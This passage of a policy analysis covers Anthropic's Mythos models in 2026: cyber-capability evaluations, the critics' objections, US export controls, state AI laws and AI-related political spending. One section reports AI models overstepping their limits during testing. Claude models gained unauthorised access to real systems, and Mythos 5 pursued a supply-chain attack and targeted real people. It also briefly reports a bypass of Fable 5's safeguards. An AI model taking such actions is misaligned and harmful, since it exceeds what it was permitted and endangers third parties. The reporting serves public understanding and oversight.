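A second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this because the model had got stuck on the ordinary computing parts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Cooling Tower is the AISI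 test most relevant to Anthropic's warning about the energy grid, although it too had no active defenders.

AISI also measured how quickly models were improving at cyber tasks. It estimated how long human experts would need for various tasks, then calculated how long a task models could complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

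AISI did not know whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its test suite contained only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities.

### How far ahead of the trend

The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index. According to its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

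If the earlier trend had continued, AI developers would have reached the same score around November 2026, though it could have been any time from July 2026 to May 2027. Mythos Preview therefore brought the danger forward by several months, leaving governments and defenders less time to prepare.

The seven-month figure is not fully independent of Anthropic. Epoch attributed much of the jump to four sets of tests: AISI's ranges, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-Bench. Anthropic created SCONE-Bench and supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic's involvement doesn't make the results wrong, and AISI's ranges also show a jump, but a different choice of benchmarks might have produced a somewhat different figure.

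The gap was much larger in Anthropic's own comparison on a single program, Firefox 147, for which Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181.

#### The uncertain gain in discovery

Epoch was less sure about discovery because available benchmarks do not measure it well, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had published. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) put the June count at about 1,500, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview.

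But spending also rose. Anthropic was subsidising its partners' searches, and OpenAI had started a similar effort called Daybreak. Organisations that search harder will find more flaws even with an older model, so Epoch AI couldn't tell how many more vulnerabilities Mythos Preview would find on the same budget. It thought the model's main advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

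IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* instead describes the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities as Mythos Preview's most significant advance. Epoch's caution is more convincing because it accounts for the extra spending. The distinction matters less to a government planning for a surge of patches, since maintainers have to deal with every report, whichever model produced it.

### The sceptics and the replies

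The best evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model had found one low-severity vulnerability. Epoch also counted four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier tools and concluded that the excitement about it was mainly marketing.

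Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its developers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview probably found little because few flaws remained. This supports Epoch's view that earlier AI tools were already good at discovery. The result is weaker evidence about software that few people have checked, and no evidence of how well the model builds exploits.

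AISLE, a start-up, also questioned whether finding vulnerabilities required such a powerful model. It said some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. However, recognising a flaw that someone has already found can be much easier than searching a large program for an unknown one. Wiblin also noted that other models might have found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, but none had.

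If AISLE is right, the danger is more widespread than Anthropic suggested, because anyone can run a small open model cheaply. Wiblin argued that society should respond to what AI can do, regardless of which company made the model. That argument supports Anthropic's general warning but weakens the case for its proposed rules, which would cover only the largest developers.

In April, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, guessed in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the danger was probably not as bad as Anthropic claimed. He had no access to Mythos Preview at the time. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that Anthropic had not made clear how much people had helped it.

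Outsiders have since answered part of that complaint. AISI ran attacks in which the model worked without human help, but Cloudflare had to do a lot of preparation. It got poor results when it just told a model to look for vulnerabilities, and much better ones when it gave about 50 AI agents narrow tasks and had another agent challenge their findings. An unskilled attacker might get much less out of Mythos Preview than Cloudflare did, at least until someone shares a good harness.

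Marcus still agreed with Anthropic that governments should oversee powerful models. He argued that people cannot tell real danger from marketing, and that without oversight they depend on the judgement of individual chief executives. Someone can therefore doubt Anthropic's evidence and still support independent evaluation.

### Stronger models since April

On 30 April, about three weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI found the two models at a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the hardest capture-the-flag tasks and Mythos Preview on 68.6%. The Mythos Preview score was slightly below the 73% that AISI had published earlier in April.

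Epoch later explained that the models had looked so similar because some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. On harder benchmarks, the version that Anthropic gave its partners was well ahead at building exploits.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then overtook Mythos. The clearest comparison is CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security company Irregular in which a model must complete an attack from beginning to end. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 59%, about twice Mythos Preview's.

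| Test | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts; newer version: 6 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench | Mythos Preview: 29.2%; Mythos 5: 36.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27%; GPT-6 Astra: 59% |
| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview: highest score as of May | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
| Zero Energy | Not included in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol: no successes; GPT-6 Astra: all 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: all 12 runs |

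The perfect score on ExploitBench appears in Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved it without human help.

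*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same results. The range again had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, Zero Energy partly addresses AISI's main reservation about its April test, because the network followed many of the security practices that experts recommend.

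#### When attackers might catch up

OpenAI had a Mythos-class model sooner than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic forecast in June, since AISI was already publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra in September. But OpenAI is only one company, and it puts safeguards on its public models.

The July statement's phrase "wrong hands" applies more to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. In July, AISI estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026.

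However, AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a joint test the same month, AISI and CAISI, the US testing body, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

### Attacks and accidents since the general release

The expected wave of attacks was slow to appear. In September, more than three months after Fable 5's release, officials had not seen attacks rise to match the surge in patches. On 3 November, Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not observed a corresponding increase in exploitation.

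Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) described how attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

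These attacks differ from the danger described in the July statement. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools did not let attackers do anything they couldn't normally do. AI let them work faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply. The agency thought that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of this activity.

The NCSC's account does not connect the attacks to Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This is only weak evidence that nobody has misused these models, because illegal resellers could offer access to Fable 5 as easily as to other commercial models, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. In the spring, Wiblin suggested three possible explanations for the lack of visible disasters: working safeguards, undetected breaches and slow-moving criminals. The first two still apply.

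The best documented harm came from accidents during testing. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company had misconfigured its test environment, which gave the models internet access. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

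Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that the models ran without cyber safeguards in all of these tests. AISI later wrote that Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's systems rely on) and that the AI agents involved had targeted real people and organisations.

US Representative Greg Casar questioned whether Anthropic, which had reviewed 141,006 test runs, had found every case. In a follow-up letter, he complained that the company had not said which models and dates the review covered, or how often its models had exceeded their permitted limits in internal use.

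No hostile user caused these incidents, so they are not examples of Mythos "in the wrong hands". They are closer to the loss of control that Anthropic warned about in February but left out of its July statement. Both disclosures came later, but they suggest that the statement's account of the danger was too narrow.

### Which wording the evidence supports

Anthropic's best-supported claim is that AI models "continue to improve at a rapid pace." Anthropic offered almost no evidence for this in July, but AISI had already published its doubling times, and GPT-6 Astra's results in the autumn strengthened the case.

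The claim about "thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities" is also sound, although most of the total came from Anthropic's partners, who rated flaws in their own software. The public can only partly check the claim that some of these vulnerabilities were in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic has described flaws in OpenBSD and Linux, and Mozilla has confirmed many in Firefox. For some unpatched flaws, Anthropic published hashes, which are short codes calculated from documents without revealing their contents. Once Anthropic releases the documents, anyone can recalculate the codes to confirm that it has not changed the text.

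Finding a flaw in every operating system is a much weaker ability than breaking into every computer. In April, Wiblin described Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the line, partly because iPhones are very hard to attack and Anthropic had not published enough to show that the model could defeat fully updated Windows, Mac and Linux systems. The July statement does not repeat this overstatement.

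Anthropic wrote that it had restricted access to Mythos so that defenders could fix the weaknesses "before anyone could exploit them". That accurately describes its aim, but according to the May figures, most of the open-source flaws it had reported were still unpatched, and attackers could have found the same ones.

Anthropic warned only that models like Mythos Preview "could" threaten hospitals and the energy grid. In July the evidence supported this for weakly defended networks that an attacker had already entered. Many hospitals and small utilities may fit that description, but Anthropic did not mention this limitation. Zero Energy has since made the broader warning more plausible, and the headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years.

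The phrase "models like this" was better than naming Mythos alone, because by December OpenAI had the strongest published results on AISI's ranges. Restricting Anthropic's models would therefore not have removed the danger.

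## Whether government already had the powers it needed

In its July statement, Anthropic asked for a law that would let government slow or block dangerous models. Less than six weeks earlier, the US Commerce Department had used a 2018 law to force two of Anthropic's own models off the market. The government therefore already had some power to act, but the department had used export controls, which legally cover only foreign users, and the AI measures then in force mostly required companies to publish and report information.

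| Measure | In force | Main requirements | Could it stop an unsafe release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar duties, incident reports within 72 hours, registration with the state | Not on safety grounds |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | An audit alone would not |
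| Executive order of 2 June | Since June 2026 | Voluntary government review of advanced models before release | No |
| Export controls | Applied to two models from 12 to 30 June 2026 | A licence before foreign nationals could use them | Only for foreign users |

### The state laws

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), collected in AGORA, a database of AI laws, mainly covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train. That computing threshold is ten times the one in Anthropic's framework. A covered company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it deploys a new model, and send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

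The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its August rate of revenue.

A company would break the law if it released a model without the safeguards its plan had promised. But the company writes the plan, and it can withdraw a promise as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law also barely covers the danger Anthropic described in July. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It would probably exclude an attack on a hospital that criminals directed themselves after using a model to find a flaw. New York's law has the same wording. This gap is a better argument for new legislation than Anthropic's point about the speed of AI progress.

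In one respect, California already requires more than Anthropic proposed. A company must publish a report on a model when it makes the model available to any third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to check their own software, so the law probably required a report in April, assuming the model exceeded the computing threshold. Anthropic's framework would require a system card only once the general public had access.

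New York's legislature passed a bill that included a power to block models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, or for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

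Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. That version brought the law closer to California's. Its text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, omits the ban on dangerous deployments and sets maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. Large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate a model in New York, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the state cannot refuse it on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

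Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The first audits are due in 2028, too late to help with Mythos Preview or any model soon after it.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. He had put off signing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

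In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

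The review is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, which became important ten days later. The test is classified, so the public cannot check whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

Trump also started some of the preparation that Anthropic called for in July. He gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and companies would confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. He told the national cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. These measures resemble the cyber resilience proposals in Anthropic's framework, but they depend on money Congress has already approved, and a later president could cancel them.

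### The June export controls

Before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Anthropic worked with the US government, AISI and private organisations to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

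Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what this meant. David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

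At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

#### Who lost access, and why

Reports differ on who lost access because Lutnick's order covered fewer people than the shutdown that followed. The order applied to foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, but not to lawful permanent residents. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it cut off everyone. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) describes the order, while *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the shutdown. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

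The press also disagreed about whether the government gave a reason. Zafar's headline refers to controls that the department "never explained", and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. But Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. He gave no evidence for this, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would make possible.

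#### Talks and the return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that many weaker models could identify them. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If so, Fable 5 gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But the comparison covered only the flaws in the report, so it does not measure how much more someone might have achieved with the same technique. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

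On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Bove put the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In his letter, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, summarised from Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

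- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was still unclear which technical or policy changes had satisfied the department, especially on access by foreign nationals.

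Anthropic separately promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide computing power and staff to help test them. By July, it had accepted some of the scrutiny it wanted Congress to impose on the whole industry. Its competitors had made no such agreement under threat of a renewed ban, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to want one law for everyone.

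In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The administration had delayed the general release without issuing an order, less than a month after Trump described the review of new models as voluntary.

### Controls on models and controls on chips

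Anthropic supports export controls on chips but objected to the June controls on its models. These positions are compatible because the two kinds of controls work differently.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Chips are physical goods, so officials can restrict sales to particular countries and, at least in principle, trace where the chips go. An AI model such as Fable 5 runs on its developer's computers, and customers anywhere send it requests over the internet.

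The Commerce Department had often stopped sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China with "is informed" letters, which tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote that June was the first time the department had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thought the government's legal argument was plausible, but found it far from clear whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

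Harvard Law Review is more sceptical. People who use Fable 5 receive its answers but never see its weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It could argue that giving a foreign company access transfers the technology, because the company could distill the model from its answers. But the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

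A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, after Anthropic had complied and negotiated.

Anthropic's own policy requests could strengthen the government's position. The company has warned for months about distillation, and Commerce could cite that danger to defend its order. Anthropic also wants Congress to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely in foreign data centres. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cover remote access to controlled technology. If the government also classed advanced models as controlled technology, such a law could give it a much firmer basis for another order like June's.

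### How much of a gap remained

The June episode weakens any claim that government could not act in time. Commerce intervened three days after Fable 5's release, faster than it could have under most versions of Anthropic's proposal.

But the shutdown was total partly because Anthropic could not verify users' nationality. If it had been able to, it could have kept serving Americans, including any who might misuse the model. Developers now have a strong reason to build such checks, so a similar order might remove a model only from foreign users. Export controls are meant to keep technology from other countries, and they are a poor fit for a model that could escape its developer's control or help a domestic attacker.

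The export rules would also do little about open-weight models, because they exempt software that its developer has already made widely available. Anthropic's framework would come too late once such a model has been released, though the government could use it to punish the developer.

A power that the government might lose in court is also less useful in an emergency. Anthropic obeyed within hours, but a company with less to lose from a dispute with the government might sue before complying.

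### The June order and the limits Anthropic proposed

On 12 June Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order did not meet that standard. Anthropic had published its framework two days before it received the letter, so it did not invent these conditions in response.

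Under the framework's limits, an agency would need a defined violation, might have to persuade a court, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. Lutnick did none of this when he acted against one company by private letter. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to apply the same controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities.

It is harder to establish whether the government tested the model properly. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards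 and agreed that they were extremely strong. CAISI may have reached that view after the order, and the government has not published an assessment that would settle the matter.

At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. When Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer suggests that companies have much less freedom to refuse the June order's review than the word "voluntary" implies.

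Someone who fears a powerful regulator could disagree with Anthropic and argue that if officials will stretch an old law to act against a company they are quarrelling with, a new law might only give them more power to do so. Anthropic's proposed limits partly address this objection, since a court could reject an arbitrary order. But unless Congress also restricted the export power, Commerce could ignore the new procedure and send another letter.

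### The Pentagon dispute

The dispute began earlier in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a national security label that Rozenshtein considered legally dubious. When Commerce imposed its controls in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated and wrote that events were proving the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

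His reaction made the export order look political, but it doesn't prove that Lutnick had the same motive. Amazon's findings are another possible explanation for the order, and the administration restored both models within three weeks.

The courts have since disagreed about such designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the designation still stood in mid-November.

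The Wall Street Journal's suggestion that the July donation could revive the feud was reasonable, because Anthropic was funding opposition to policies the White House favoured. But the Pentagon case was already in court by then, so the later rulings are not evidence that the donation caused new trouble.

### Preemption and federal bills

Before June, the administration took a "light touch" approach to AI and tried to override state laws, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026). Trump issued an order on preempting state AI laws in December 2025. His June order does not mention preempting them, although the law firm Lathrop GPM (2026) presents it as building on the December order.

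The state laws already leave room for a federal system. California's does not apply where federal law preempts it. Both California and New York can let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's, provided the federal rules are at least equivalent. New York also adopted several of California's definitions. Following both laws is therefore less burdensome than the phrase "patchwork of state rules" suggests, although their deadlines for reporting incidents differ.

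The main dispute in Congress moved from whether to have federal rules to how strong they should be. By October, members had at least two texts to consider, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Anthropic was circulating. The June episode partly supports Hashim's warning that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous release, because the draft would require a judge and Lutnick did not need one. But the warning would be right in practice only if the new procedure replaced the export power or discouraged officials from using it.

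Trump's own position remained unclear. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He might accept a modest federal law, but the second remark makes it unlikely that he would sign one giving the government strong power to block models.

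In December, Amodei was still urging Congress to act. New York had already opened registration for large developers, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November, and the state's law was due to take effect on 1 January.

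## What the money could be used for and what it achieved

The Wall Street Journal called Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action midterm spending, although Anthropic bars the group from using either gift to influence an election. That restriction was already public by then. On 9 July, twelve days before Anthropic announced the second gift, CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) quoted a spokesman saying that the first $20 million was for educating the public on AI policy and not for political purposes. Both descriptions could be partly right, because money given for education may let a group spend more of its other money on elections.

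### What the restriction allows

If a donor attaches a condition to a gift, the nonprofit can spend the money only on the agreed purpose. Anthropic requires that its gifts support the group's "public education and policy mission". This would cover research, polling, lobbying for AI laws and advertising about them, but not passing the money to a super PAC, since super PACs exist to influence elections.

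Issue advertisements, which take a position on a political question without telling viewers how to vote, are harder to classify. Public First Action could describe the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found and ask viewers to support independent testing, without mentioning any candidate. It could also run an advertisement in a senator's home state in October that praises the senator's record on AI and asks viewers to phone the office with their thanks. The second advertisement wouldn't ask for votes, but it would probably help the senator win some. A strict reading of Anthropic's wording excludes it, though a more lenient reader would allow it because it never mentions the election.

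Outsiders cannot check which reading the group follows. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) points out that a 501(c)(4) does not have to disclose its spending or its donors. The public can see what Public First Action gives to super PACs only because the super PACs report it.

### Whether restricted money frees other money

The figures in this example are invented. A nonprofit has $60 million from donors who set no conditions. It plans to spend $45 million on education and policy and $15 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education and policy only.

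| | Without the gift | With the gift, plans unchanged | With the gift, other money moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and policy | $45 million | $65 million | $45 million |
| Elections | $15 million | $15 million | $35 million |
| Total | $60 million | $80 million | $80 million |

The nonprofit spends the company's $20 million entirely on education, so it keeps its promise even if it moves its other money to election spending. If it does move that money, the gift has more than doubled its election budget.

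A restricted gift can free only as much as the group would otherwise have spent on the same purpose. If the nonprofit had planned to spend $5 million on education, the gift would free at most $5 million. A 501(c)(4) will usually have more non-election spending than that for a gift to replace, since election work cannot be its main activity. The gift also raises the limit on election work. If "main" means more than half of all spending, raising a group's total spending from $60 million to $80 million raises that limit from just under $30 million to just under $40 million.

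This matters little unless the group is short of election money. By the end of June Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, about $60 million of it from donors other than Anthropic. According to Koltai's figures, it gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to the super PAC Public First, a total of $24.3 million. The other donors' money could have covered that more than twice over, so the second gift probably made little difference to how much the group could spend on the midterms.

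The argument is stronger for the first gift, when the group had less money. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page that tracks the network's finances, Public First Action sent its super PACs $5.5 million between 17 and 24 February, within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. Knowing that Anthropic would pay for education may have made the group more willing to spend other money on campaigns. But Texas and North Carolina, where the network was backing candidates, held their primaries on 3 March, so the super PACs needed money in February anyway.

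Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that if Public First Action respected Anthropic's restriction, the same $5.5 million must have come from other donors, who have not revealed their names. That reasoning now applies to the full $24.3 million. Brad Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had donated, but the group does not publish a list of donors. Anthropic's restriction may keep its own money out of elections, but it also leaves voters less informed about who funds the election spending.

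### What the two networks raised and spent

The fundraising totals the groups announce include money that never appears in election filings. Super PACs must report their independent expenditures, the sums they spend to support or oppose candidates, in those filings. The two kinds of figure are therefore not directly comparable.

| Date | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
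| Mid-April 2026 | | Says it has raised more than $140 million |
| End of June | Says it has raised more than $80 million; has spent about $20 million in 11 races | Has spent more than $24 million; has backed 28 candidates and opposed Alex Bores; lead committee holds $31.5 million |
| 21 July | Anthropic announces another $20 million | |
| Early December | Has spent $26.4 million for or against 16 candidates | Has spent $37.6 million in 50 races |

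Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) gives the April total, and its *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) gives the cash balance. CNBC compiled the other figures for June. Public First's December total comes from Transformer, and its rival's comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

Much of the money on both sides is not publicly visible. Leading the Future's super PACs have reported raising $80.8 million, about $59 million less than the network said it had in April. The difference may include pledges and money held by Build American AI, the network's own 501(c)(4). With Anthropic's second gift, Public First Action's announced total is at least $100 million, about four times what it passed to its super PACs. The rest could have been spent on education, lobbying and staff, or could still be unspent.

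Trackers also disagree about how much the Public First network spent on elections. Citation Needed counts $23.3 million, about $3 million less than Transformer. More than half of the gap comes from one race, in which Citation Needed counts $13.2 million spent on Bores and Transformer counts $15 million. That race ended in June, so later spending cannot explain the difference. The trackers may have treated overlapping or amended filings differently.

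On either count, the network spent far less after June than it had planned. In July Carson said it would spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, but Citation Needed lists only 14. By Transformer's figures, the network spent only about $6 million after June, so the second gift was not followed by the surge in campaign spending that the Journal's description might lead readers to expect.

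Both networks seem to have concluded that voters disliked AI money. Sledge calculated in late October that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, but that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

### Personal gifts and lobbying

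Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the super PAC Public First on 4 May, seven weeks before the New York primary. His earlier political gifts had been much smaller, such as $5,000 in 2020 to support Joe Biden (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*). Public First (2026) filed its report for April to June on 15 July, about three weeks after the primary.

Five other people at Anthropic gave to the same committee in June:

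| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 4 May | $1,000,000 |
| Peter Lofgren | 8 June | $999,900 |
| Jan Leike | 8 June | $400,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | 10 June | $250,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | 11 June | $500,000 |
| Adam Jermyn | 22 June | $5,000 |
| Total | | $3,154,900 |

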